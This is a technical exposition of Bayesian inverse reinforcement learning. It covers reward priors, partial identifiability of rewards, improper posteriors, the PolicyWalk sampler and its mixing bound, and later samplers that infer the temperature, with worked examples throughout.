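P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to tend to have similar rewards. For example, if two neighbouring states can each have a reward of −1 or 1, with J = −0.5 and H = 0, they have the same reward with probability 0.73. The rewards also need a bound, because otherwise the products R(s)R(s′) can grow without limit and the density has no finite integral.

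Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. They compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors in games of about 10 to 1,000 states. The Ising prior gave a smaller error in the inferred rewards, and they describe the improvement as significant. They plot only the reward error, so the result doesn't show whether the learned policies also improved. The games also had the kind of structure that the Ising prior assumes. The test therefore supports using knowledge about a task when the observer has it, but it doesn't show how well the prior performs when the similarity it assumes is absent.

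### One observation under different priors

The fork from the previous section shows how much the prior can change the inferred reward. The first branch gives a reward of x per step, the second gives 0, and γ = 0.9. With β = 1, a single observation of the agent taking the first branch has likelihood 1/(1 + exp(−9x)).

Suppose that the prior for x is uniform on [−1, 1], with density 1/2. The likelihoods of x and −x add up to 1, so the average likelihood under this prior, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, is 1/2. The two halves cancel, and the posterior density is

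P(x | D) = 1/(1 + exp(−9x)) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The integral of this function is ln(1 + exp(9x))/9. It increases by about (ln 2)/9, or 0.077, between −1 and 0, so the observation lowers the probability that x is negative from 50% to 7.7%. The posterior mean is about 0.48. The density is nearly flat over most of the positive range and peaks at x = 1 only because the prior ends there. If the observer had chosen Rmax = 10, the same observation would have put the peak at 10 and the mean at about 5.

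Now suppose that the prior is Laplacian with b = 0.5, which gives x the same average size as the uniform prior on [−1, 1]. The prior density is exp(−2|x|). It is symmetric, so the denominator is again 1/2, and the posterior density is

P(x | D) = 2 exp(−2|x|) / (1 + exp(−9x)).

The peak is where the slope of the logarithm is zero. For positive x this gives 9/(1 + exp(9x)) = 2, so exp(9x) = 3.5 and x ≈ 0.14. The mean hardly changes, but the peak falls from 1 to 0.14.

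| Prior for x | Posterior probability that x < 0 | Posterior mean | Posterior peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 7.7% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Laplacian, b = 0.5 | 12% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Laplacian, b = 0.1 | 32% | 0.06 | 0 |

Under a Laplacian prior with b = 0.1, the posterior peak stays at exactly zero after one observed choice. Above zero, the log-prior falls with a slope of 10, while the log-likelihood of one choice rises with a slope of only 4.5 near zero. Three consistent choices have a combined slope of 13.5, which is enough to move the peak. An observer who reports the peak under this prior will therefore give many states a reward of exactly zero. A Gaussian prior is flat at its top, so even one choice shifts the peak, to about 0.04 if σ = 0.1. The posterior mean is positive under every prior in the table.

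### What demonstrations leave open

More demonstrations may not bring these answers closer together, because the likelihood does not depend on every feature of the reward function. Even unlimited demonstrations, which would reveal the exact probability of every action, would not fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β. For rewards R(s, a, s′), which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, they found that two kinds of change to the reward function, alone or combined, leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same, and no other change does.

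The first is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted Φ(s′) subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state. The value of every action in that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

The second kind of change moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. If an action has two equally likely outcomes with rewards of 4 and 0, the observer cannot rule out rewards of 2 and 2.

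Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a matching result by a different route, for an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. They showed that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any value function v that the observer cares to choose, exactly one reward function produces both:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′), summing over s′.

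Here λ is the weight of the bonus, and 1/λ plays the role of β. Counting the unknowns explains the result. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 entries, but the policy gives only 300 independent numbers because the four action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 100 correspond to the freely chosen values v(s). This agent's softmax differs a little from the 2007 model, but according to Skalse and colleagues, both leave exactly the same features of the reward undetermined.

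### When the reward depends only on the state

The 2007 model allows much less freedom because its rewards depend on the state alone, so reward cannot be moved between outcomes. Potential shaping is possible only if, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected value of Φ. Otherwise the new reward would depend on the action. A constant Φ = k always meets this condition and adds (γ − 1)k to every reward.

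Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They proved that in a deterministic environment, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. In the two-state world, the agent can go from A to either A or B, so the states are linked and only a constant is undetermined. At the fork, the two branches are linked to each other but not to the fork, because no action leads back to it, so the fork's own reward is undetermined too.

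A larger example is a chessboard on which a piece must move at every step to a square that shares an edge with its current one, so it alternates between black and white squares. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white one leaves the demonstrator's behaviour the same, although the two reward functions differ by more than a constant. A piece on a black square gains 0.9 now and loses 0.9 × 1 at the next step, so the changes cancel whatever route it takes. A piece on a white square loses 1 at once, and all later changes cancel. If the piece could also stand still on even one square, it could reach either colour from there, and only a constant added to every reward would remain undetermined.

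### Where the prior has the last word

When several reward functions make the demonstrations equally probable, the prior alone determines their relative posterior probabilities. Suppose a long record in the two-state world has established that B is worth exactly 1 more than A. A Gaussian prior centred on zero then makes −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B the most likely rewards. The Beta prior with Rmax = 1 allows only 0 for A and 1 for B. The uniform prior on [−1, 1] makes every reward between −1 and 0 for A equally likely.

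The disagreement is harmless if the observer only wants to act well in the same environment, since all these reward functions have the same optimal policies, but it can matter in a new environment. On the chessboard, suppose all squares are really worth the same, but the observer has settled on the altered reward function. If the rules change so that the piece can stand still, the optimal policy under the altered rewards is to stay on a black square forever, even though staying there is no better than moving under the true rewards.

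The problem is worse when rewards may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly in one environment can imply any expected reward in another wherever their transition probabilities differ. The state-only rewards of the 2007 model avoid this result. Watching the same agent in a second environment, or under a second discount factor, also helps, but Cao and colleagues caution that this remedy is only as stable as the equations that connect the two cases. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can become large errors in the reward, and the prior regains much of its influence.

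For the agents with non-exponential discounting that Skalse and Abate studied, the prior can affect the recommended behaviour in the original environment too.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal behavior when an agent can end the task. If rewards stop at that point, an agent that earns 0.1 per step does better to continue, and one that earns −0.1 does better to quit. Demonstrations in such environments therefore carry information about the overall level of the rewards.

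### Improper posteriors

The improper uniform prior does not constrain reward values that the demonstrations leave unconstrained. At the fork, it gives a posterior proportional to 1/(1 + exp(−9x)) over the whole number line. This function approaches 1 as x grows, so the area under it is infinite and it cannot be normalized into a probability density. Probabilities such as that of x being below 5 are therefore undefined.

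Mistakes in the demonstrations can solve the problem at the fork. If the agent takes the first branch eight times and the second twice, the likelihood falls exponentially towards zero as the first branch's reward goes to plus or minus infinity, so its total area is finite. But this works only because the example fixes the second branch's reward at 0.

When all N rewards are unknown and the task never ends, no amount of data makes the integral of the likelihood over all reward functions finite. Any reward function can be split into its average level c and the differences between states, and the likelihood depends only on the differences. Integrating over c therefore means integrating a constant from minus infinity to infinity, which gives an infinite result.

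With a uniform prior over unbounded rewards, a Markov chain would still run, because it uses only ratios of densities, but it would never converge to a distribution. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the density unchanged, so the average reward would wander further and further from its starting point. Fixing one state's reward at zero removes this drift. It doesn't help when the demonstrator never makes a mistake, because larger rewards always fit the demonstrations at least as well. Bounding the rewards, or using a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, solves both problems.

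### Priors on feature weights

In large environments, researchers often use the feature-based reward of Abbeel and Ng, R(s) = w · φ(s), and place the prior on the weights w. A driving task with thousands of states may then have only a few unknown weights. States with similar features receive similar rewards. If the weights are independent with variance σ², the covariance between the rewards of s and s′ is σ²φ(s) · φ(s′). This prior therefore links the rewards of different states, as the Ising prior was designed to do, provided that the features capture what the demonstrator cares about.

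Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to put an upper limit on the policy loss of a learned policy without knowing the true reward. Multiplying all the weights in w by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies the policy loss by the same number. At the fork, an agent that always takes the worthless branch loses 0.9 if x = 0.1 and 90 if x = 10. A limit on the loss is therefore meaningful only if the length of w is fixed.

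Brown and Niekum therefore required the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 (‖w‖₁ = 1). This excludes only the reward function that is zero everywhere, because any other can be rescaled to meet the condition. They used a uniform prior and modified PolicyWalk so that every proposed weight vector meets the condition. They left the effect of other priors to future work.

Once the observer fixes the norm, β has to represent how consistent the demonstrator is. Fixing the norm does not remove the ambiguity from constant shifts. For example, if each branch of the fork has its own weight, the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) all satisfy ‖w‖₁ = 1 and predict the same behaviour.

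The choice of norm for bounding the reward weights is an assumption about the task. The 1-norm, the sum of absolute values, favours solutions in which many weights are zero, much as the Laplacian prior does. The 2-norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, corresponds to the Gaussian prior. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a test with 10 to 10,000 demonstrated trajectories, repeated for ten sets of demonstrations. The inferred rewards were much closer to the expert's, ignoring constant shifts, when the 1-norm bounded the weights. The paper's explanation is that the preference for zero weights suited the expert's true reward. The experiment inferred a single reward function rather than a posterior, but the same preference would enter a Bayesian analysis through the prior.

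### Priors in recent experiments

Experiments published in 2026 still use simple priors, and researchers set them with knowledge of the true rewards. For *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 gridworlds of 64 squares each. They drew the reward of every square from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, then gave the inference program the same distribution as its prior. This is a sensible way to check whether a program calculates the posterior correctly, since its 90% intervals should then contain the true reward about 90% of the time, but it does not test what happens when the prior is wrong. Ramachandran and Amir had tested a mismatched prior in their main experiments, where they drew the true rewards from a Gaussian but sampled with a uniform prior.

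The prior has considerable influence in these gridworlds. The program was given five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the expert acted in no more than 25 of the 64 squares. In a nine-square grid from the same paper, the goal was worth 100 and a hazard −30, and the prior for each square's reward was a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 66. Five demonstrations showed which way to go, but the standard deviation of the reward was still between 40 and 64 in at least five of the nine squares.

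In larger tasks, Bajgar and colleagues used Gaussian-process priors with standard deviations matched to the size of the rewards: 50 for a simulated lunar landing, 1 for highway driving and 0.5 for two Atari games. In the first two tasks, the program then adjusted the standard deviation during training, so the data helped to shape the prior as well as the posterior. A designer can look up the size of the rewards in a benchmark, but an observer inferring a person's unknown preferences would have to find the scale in some other way.

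## PolicyWalk, the 2007 sampler

To sample from the reward posterior, Ramachandran and Amir modified an existing walk, GridWalk, so that it doesn't solve the whole planning problem again at every step. They called the result PolicyWalk.

### GridWalk

In *Geometric Random Walks*, Vempala (2005) defines GridWalk on a grid of points whose coordinates are whole multiples of a step size δ. Two points are neighbours if they differ by δ in one coordinate and agree in all the others, so in N dimensions every point has 2N neighbours. At each step the program picks a neighbour at random, moves there if it lies inside the region of interest, and otherwise stays where it is.

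In this form, the walk visits all grid points in the region equally often in the long run. To sample from an uneven density, the program adds the Metropolis rule from the background section. *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Frieze and Kannan, 1999) analyses this version, which Applegate and Kannan had used in 1991 to compute volumes.

In inverse reinforcement learning, each grid point is a reward vector with one coordinate per state. With 16 states, rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the grid has 21¹⁶ points, or about 10²¹. The walk doesn't need to list them, because each step evaluates only one of the current point's 32 neighbours.

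Frieze and Kannan require a grid so fine that the density changes by at most a constant factor within the small cube around each grid point, but smaller steps make the walk slower. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so moving 20 grid spacings in one coordinate takes about 400 changes of that coordinate. Each step changes one of the N coordinates, so the walk needs about 400N steps, or 40,000 in a world of 100 states.

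On a reward posterior, GridWalk would have to find Q* afresh at every proposed point, and PolicyWalk reduces this cost.

### The algorithm step by step

PolicyWalk starts at a random grid point R and finds an optimal policy π for it by policy iteration. This standard planning method computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until no switch helps. The program stores both R and π, and then repeats the following steps:

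1. Pick one of the 2N neighbours of R at random and call it R′.
2. Compute Q^π(s, a) under R′ for every state and action, using the stored policy.
3. Check whether any state has an action with a higher Q^π than the one π takes there.
4. If so, run policy iteration for R′, starting from π, to obtain a new policy π′. If not, let π′ = π.
5. With probability min{1, p(R′)/p(R)}, replace R by R′ and π by π′. Otherwise keep both.

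Step 2 takes little computation because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, as shown in the background section. The program can therefore store a table that gives the effect of each state's reward on each Q-value. When a proposal changes one reward by δ, each Q-value changes by δ times the corresponding table entry. With 100 states and 4 actions, this takes 400 additions. Solving the 100 equations for a policy's values from scratch takes roughly a million operations, and policy iteration may have to solve such a system several times. The table has as many entries as the list of transition probabilities, and Ramachandran and Amir note that PolicyWalk's memory use grows no faster than GridWalk's.

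Step 3 applies the optimality test from the background section to π. If π passes, it is still optimal under R′, so the proposal is in the same optimality region and the Q-values from step 2 are the Q* needed for the likelihood. If π fails, the proposal is in a different region and has a new optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir observe that this policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

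The program replans before it decides whether to accept a proposal, so it also replans for border crossings that it then rejects. How much time PolicyWalk saves depends on how often proposals cross a border, and Ramachandran and Amir give no figures for that. With the same random numbers, PolicyWalk still visits the same reward vectors as GridWalk, because both use Q* at every point.

The published algorithm has no stopping rule and returns a single reward vector. To estimate the posterior mean, a program has to record R after every step and average the recorded values.

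### Three moves on the fork

At the fork from the earlier sections, the first branch gives a reward of x per step and the second gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, their Q-values are 9x and 0. The observer has seen the agent take the first branch once, and the prior for x is uniform on [−1, 1]. Since x is the only unknown, the grid is a line, with 11 points when δ = 0.2. The walk is at x = 0, and the stored policy takes the first branch.

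The program first proposes x = 0.2. The branches are then worth 1.8 and 0, so the stored policy passes the test. The likelihood rises from 0.50 to 0.86, and since the ratio is above 1, the program accepts the proposal.

Next the program proposes going back to x = 0. Both branches are then worth 0, and a tie does not count as a failure, so the policy stays the same. The ratio is 0.50/0.86 = 0.58. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the move if the number is below 0.58. If it draws 0.74, it rejects the move and records x = 0.2 a second time.

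Suppose the walk later returns to x = 0 and the program proposes x = −0.2. The stored policy's branch is now worth −1.8 and the other branch is worth 0, so the policy fails the test. Policy iteration then switches the action at the fork. The likelihood is 0.14, and the program accepts the proposal with probability 0.28.

In this small world, the new policy gives the same likelihood as the old one because no action leads back to the fork. Replanning matters when the value of one choice depends on later choices. Suppose the agent first reaches a junction, where it can go on to the fork or leave for a state worth 0. Neither the junction nor the fork gives a reward, and the observer has seen the agent go on. At x = −0.2, the old policy would still take the first branch at the fork, so going on would be worth 0.9 × (−1.8) = −1.62, and the likelihood would be 0.17. An optimal agent would take the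 second branch, so going on is worth 0 and the correct likelihood is 0.50. A sampler without the policy test would give this reward function about a third of its correct likelihood.

### The rapid-mixing theorem

Even if each step takes little computation, the walk is impractical if it needs too many steps. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and sufficiently small rewards, the number of steps grows only as the square of the number of states.

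The proof depends on the shape of the posterior. As Vempala explains, a random walk mixes slowly when the space has a bottleneck, meaning that it can be divided into two parts that the walk rarely moves between. A density is log-concave if its logarithm, plotted along the line between any two points, never falls below the straight line joining its values at those points. Such a density, for example a Gaussian, cannot have two peaks with a valley between them.

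A near-log-concave density may fall short of this by a fixed amount κ:

ln p(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ λ ln p(R₁) + (1 − λ) ln p(R₂) − κ, for every λ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 3, for example, the density halfway between two equally high peaks may drop to e⁻³, or 5%, of their height.

Ramachandran and Amir relied on a result by Applegate and Kannan about such densities on a cube, here the set of reward vectors with all entries between −Rmax and Rmax. GridWalk comes within ε of the target distribution after a number of steps that is at most proportional to

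N² · Rmax² · L² · e^(2κ) · ln(1/ε).

L limits how steep the log-density is, so if no reward changes by more than h, ln p changes by at most Lh. The factor Rmax²L² reflects how many steps a random walk needs to cross the cube. A suitably fine grid has a spacing of about 1/L, so the cube is about 2Rmax·L spacings wide, and crossing it takes roughly the square of that number of steps.

The next step is to find κ and L for the reward posterior. Ignoring constants, Ramachandran and Amir take ln p to be β times the sum of the Q*-values of the observed actions. They compare this with the same expression for an arbitrary fixed policy π. The second expression is linear in the rewards, so it has no shortfall, and it is never larger than the first because no policy does better than the optimal one. All Q-values lie between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so with N observed actions the two expressions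 differ by at most 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ). This bound can serve as κ.

If Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, κ stays constant as the number of states grows. For L, Ramachandran and Amir divide the largest possible change in ln p by the largest possible distance between two reward vectors, but this ratio does not limit the slope between nearby vectors. A direct argument gives the same order of growth. If no reward changes by more than h, no Q*-value changes by more than h/(1 − γ), so L is at most βN/(1 − γ). The factors N², 1/N² and N² multiply to N², so the bound becomes O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

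### What small rewards cost

The theorem depends on the condition that Rmax shrinks as 1/N. Without it, the bound contains the factor e^(2κ) = exp(4βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)), which is enormous even for modest problems. The table shows this factor for N = 100, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The last column gives the model's maximum probability that the demonstrator chooses the better of two actions when no reward exceeds Rmax in magnitude.

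| Rmax | Factor in the bound | Highest probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁴⁰⁰⁰ | above 0.9999999 |
| 1/100 | e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.545 |
| 1/4000 | e, about 2.7 | 0.501 |

Even with Rmax = 1/N, the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Making it small requires rewards so tiny that the demonstrator is almost indifferent between actions. At Rmax = 1/100, an observer would already struggle to distinguish the demonstrator from a random agent. In 100 choices between two actions, the demonstrator picks the better one at most 54 or 55 times on average, while a random agent picks it 50 times, give or take 5.

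Ramachandran and Amir write that the condition is "not really a restriction", because the observer can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. They are right about the policy, but scaling the rewards at a fixed β changes the posterior, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the rewards. Dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing β by 100. The observer could compensate by multiplying β by 100, but κ contains the same product, so it would return to its old value.

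The effect on the posterior can be large. Suppose the agent took the first branch of the fork ten times out of ten. With β = 1 and a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the probability that x is negative is about 0.003%. If the fork belongs to a world of 100 states and the observer limits x to between −0.01 and 0.01, the same ten choices give a probability of 39%. Multiplying x by 100 afterwards does not change this figure. The rescaled mean is about 0.15, which is still positive, so an observer who only wants a policy would choose the right branch, but the posterior greatly understates how certain the observer should be that x is positive.

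Under the theorem's condition, the highest posterior density in the cube is at most e^κ times the lowest, regardless of the number of states. The proof therefore establishes fast mixing by limiting how far all the demonstrations together can move the posterior away from the prior.

The proof also uses N for both the number of states and the number of observed actions. With m observed actions, κ is 2βm·Rmax/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens as more data are collected unless the rewards shrink as 1/m. In a 100-state world with Rmax = 1/100 and 1,000 observed actions, the factor in the bound is e⁴⁰⁰.

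The missing normaliser, discussed with the likelihood above, matters less for the proof than for the sampler's answers. With two actions per state, the log-probability of one choice, including the normaliser, varies by at most 2βγRmax/(1 − γ) over the whole cube. A function's shortfall can't exceed the amount the function varies, so κ for m choices is at most 2βγm·Rmax/(1 − γ), slightly below the published value. A corrected proof would reach a similar bound and need the same condition.

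Gaussian and Laplacian priors are log-concave, so using them instead of the uniform prior does not increase κ, although it does increase L. The Ising prior and the U-shaped Beta prior are not log-concave, so the proof does not apply to them as directly.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of steps, so a limit of e⁴⁰⁰⁰ doesn't prove that the walk is slow. A real posterior may be much easier to sample than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the walk is fast at the settings an observer would normally want to use.

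### Posteriors with several peaks

The posterior in inverse reinforcement learning may have a difficult shape. Ramachandran and Amir describe it as typically multimodal, meaning that it has several peaks.

The junction example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second branch of the fork is worth y per step instead of 0, and the observer sees the agent go on from the junction 20 times but cannot see which branch it then takes. Going on is worth 8.1 times the larger of x and y, so either a high x or a high y explains the record. With a Laplacian prior (b = 0.1) on each, the posterior peaks at about x = 0.34, y = 0 and again at x = 0, y = 0.34. To get from one peak to the other, the walk has to cross the line x = y, where the density is at most 6% of its height at the peaks. PolicyWalk can cross this valley, but it will spend long stretches on one side. If the program stops too soon, its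 output may suggest that one branch is worthless.

Later theory has not removed the problem. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analysed hit-and-run, a walk that can take long steps because it picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on it. For densities within a factor of e^(κ/2) of a log-concave one, the paper's bound on the number of steps grows as e^(6κ). The reward posterior in the 2007 proof satisfies this condition, and for N = 100 and Rmax = 1/100 the exponential term in the bound is e¹²⁰, far larger than GridWalk's e⁴⁰.

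The best current guarantees apply to densities that are exactly log-concave. Kook and Vempala (2025) improved them in *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* for samplers that, like PolicyWalk, can only evaluate the density at chosen points. Their sampler also needs a warm start, a starting distribution that already resembles the target. Starting from a small ball can be exponentially worse in the number of dimensions, so they first run the sampler through a series of easier distributions that approach the target. PolicyWalk instead starts from one random reward vector.

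Researchers may now replace PolicyWalk's random neighbours with better proposals. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log-density to propose distant but still probable points. In the paper's experiments, which also used a faster sampler for one environment, each chain ran for 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more, and the program kept every second sample.

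### The experiments on random MDPs

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, whose true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of imperfect agent. One used Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions by trial and error. They set its learning rate so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other agent planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly below the task's horizon.

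Ramachandran and Amir gave the agents' trajectories to PolicyWalk, with a uniform prior, and to Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000. They measured reward loss (the Euclidean distance between the inferred and true reward vectors) and policy loss. They report that PolicyWalk did substantially better on both measures for both agents.

The test is stronger because neither agent follows the softmax model exactly. The short-sighted agent always ignores rewards more than k steps away, whereas the model treats mistakes as random. The prior was also wrong (see the previous section). The lower policy loss is therefore evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors in its assumptions.

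The comparison is less informative about why the Bayesian method did better. Ng and Russell's algorithm treats the observed policy as optimal, so a single bad action imposes an inequality that the true reward may violate. The Bayesian method differs in its likelihood, its prior and its averaging over many reward functions, and the experiment did not test these differences separately.

Reward loss is the weaker of the two measures. If N true rewards have standard deviation σ, a guess of zero for every state is about σ√N away from them, while a random draw from the correct Gaussian is √2 times as far away. A method can therefore lower its reward loss by keeping its estimates near zero, even if it learns nothing from the demonstrations. The posterior mean under a symmetric prior does this, whereas a linear programme like Ng and Russell's often pushes rewards to the limits of their range. Ramachandran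 and Amir did not include an all-zero guess for comparison. It would do badly on policy loss, because all policies are equally good when every reward is zero. The Euclidean distance also tends to grow with √N, so a rising curve doesn't necessarily mean that the inference is worse in larger worlds.

The experiments do not test the rapid-mixing theorem either. Ramachandran and Amir do not report β, Rmax, δ, the number of demonstrations, the length of the chains or the running time, so readers cannot tell whether the rewards met the 1/N condition or whether the chains for 1,000 states had converged. In a world of that size, with 20 grid spacings across the reward range, the walk would need about 400,000 steps for each reward to cross the range once. A low policy loss does not show that a chain has converged, because a chain that has not converged may still give a useful average reward.

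### The 16-state posterior

Ramachandran and Amir also tested the posterior directly. For a 16-state MDP and one trajectory, they compared PolicyWalk's samples with what they call the true distribution, the set of generated reward vectors for which the simulated expert produced that same trajectory. Building this set is practical only for small problems. For example, if a trajectory contains ten choices between two about equally likely actions, only about one reward vector in 1,000 reproduces it.

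Ramachandran and Amir plotted the sampled rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states next to the true ones and concluded that the two distributions were very close. This is a stricter test than comparing losses, because the true distribution comes from the expert's behaviour and doesn't assume a softmax. Agreement therefore supports the likelihood and the sampler together. But the two plots would also look alike if the trajectory contained little information about these states, since both would then resemble the prior. The published plots also show only one of the 120 pairs of states in a 16-state world.

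## 2011: sampling the reward and the temperature together

In the 2007 model, the observer has to choose a value for β. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead inferred β together with the reward function. Their samplers propose a reward function and a temperature (1/β) at every step.

### A prior on policies as well as rewards

Preference elicitation, an old problem in decision theory, is the task of finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. It usually assumes that the person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis took the utility to be the discounted sum of rewards in an MDP with known transition probabilities. They were dissatisfied with the 2007 likelihood, so they separated what the agent wants from how well its behaviour achieves it.

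Their model combines a reward prior P(R) with a policy prior P(π | R). The demonstrations depend on the reward only through the policy, so Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over both:

P(R, π | D) ∝ P(D | π) P(π | R) P(R).

Here P(D | π) is the product of the probabilities that π gives to the recorded actions. Integrating the joint posterior over all policies gives the reward posterior.

For their samplers, they assumed a softmax policy, which R and β determine completely. The prior on policies then reduces to a prior on β, for which they chose a Gamma distribution. In their experiments they set both of its parameters to 1, which gives β a density of exp(−β), a mean of 1 and a 5% probability of exceeding 3.

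A prior on β doesn't remove the ambiguity between β and the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent at the fork takes the first branch on 80% of a very large number of visits, which establishes that βx ≈ 0.154. With the Gamma prior on β and a uniform prior on x between 0 and 1, the posterior mean of x is 0.44, and 90% of the probability lies between 0.09 and 0.92, a range that further visits would not narrow.

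### Proposals from the prior

The simpler of the two samplers is a Metropolis-Hastings walk that ignores its current position when it makes a proposal:

1. Draw a reward function R′ from P(R) and a coefficient β′ from the Gamma prior.
2. Compute Q* for R′, and from it the softmax policy with coefficient β′.
3. Compute L′, the probability that this policy gives to the recorded actions.
4. Move to (R′, β′) with probability min{1, L′/L}, where L is the same probability for the current pair. Otherwise repeat the current pair.

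The acceptance ratio has this simple form because the priors cancel. The posterior density is proportional to L × P(R) × P(β), and the Metropolis-Hastings rule divides it by the density of the proposal, which is P(R) × P(β).

The printed algorithms contain two slips. An earlier manuscript of *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* has max in place of min, so the program would accept every proposal and return samples from the prior. The later version has min but divides the likelihood by the prior density, which the paper's derivation does not support. The experiments used a uniform reward prior, so this division would affect only β, cancelling its Gamma prior as if all values of β had been equally likely beforehand.

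Proposals from the prior need no step size, and the walk can jump from one peak of the posterior to another in a single move, which PolicyWalk cannot do. However, each proposal is unrelated to the previous one, so the program can't reuse a nearby policy as PolicyWalk does. It has to solve a new planning problem every time.

### Why the acceptance rate falls

Once the walk reaches a reward function that explains the demonstrations well, a new draw from the prior has a good chance of acceptance only if it explains them about equally well. Suppose the demonstrations show which branch the demonstrator prefers at each of 20 separate forks. About one in a million draws from a symmetric prior matches all 20 preferences.

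More data also make matches rarer. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations typically halves the width of the posterior in every direction that the data determine. With ten such directions, a draw from the prior becomes about 1,000 times less likely to land in the region where the posterior is concentrated.

Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, calculated how long samplers of this kind must run. The number of iterations is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy between the target and the proposal, which here measures how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior. For Gaussian distributions with the same centre and 20 unknown rewards, Brown's formula gives about 580 iterations if the posterior is half as wide as the prior, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ if it is a tenth as wide. With 100 unknown rewards, even a posterior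 half as wide requires about 7 × 10¹³ iterations.

When the data determine many rewards, a short run accepts very few proposals. It then works more like a random search, which mostly repeats the best reward function found so far. A large number of states doesn't cause this by itself, because if the demonstrations carry no information about a state's reward, the posterior for that reward equals the prior and the reward adds nothing to the relative entropy.

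### Sampling the rewards that the agent received

The second sampler also draws the sequence of rewards that the agent received during the demonstrations. In this version, the reward in each state is 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. The unknown reward function is the list of these probabilities, each with a Beta prior.

The sampler alternates between drawing imaginary rewards and proposing a new reward function. It first uses the current reward function to draw an imaginary reward of 0 or 1 for every recorded step. It then treats those rewards as data to update the prior, and draws the proposed reward function from the resulting Beta distributions. For example, if the agent visited a state four times and the imaginary rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 1, a uniform prior becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 2, whose mean is 2/3. The sampler draws β from its Gamma prior as before,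 and accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing likelihoods. Sampling one group of unknowns at a time is called Gibbs sampling, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call their version a hybrid because it includes a Metropolis-Hastings step.

The imaginary rewards keep each proposal close to the current reward function in states that the agent visited often, but in states it never visited, the proposal is again a fresh draw from the prior.

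### Random MDPs and mazes

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on random MDPs and mazes. In the random MDPs, each of the four actions led to its own quarter of the states, and these quarters could overlap. They built the mazes as grids in which each square was a wall with probability 1/4, and rejected any maze with more than a quarter of its squares blocked. A move in a maze succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent square. The demonstrators followed a softmax policy. According to the plots in the earlier manuscript, β ranged from 0 to 20, the demonstrations had up to 5,000 steps, and the random MDPs had 10 to 200 states.

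The experiments compared the samplers with Ng and Russell's linear programme, the 2007 Bayesian model and MWAL (Syed and Schapire's method, which treats apprenticeship learning as a game and guards against the worst case). Every method received the same demonstrations, and results were averaged over 100 random environments. Each sampler drew 10,000 samples, with the first 2,000 as burn-in. Methods were scored by the policy loss, summed over all starting states, of the policy that was optimal under the inferred reward function.

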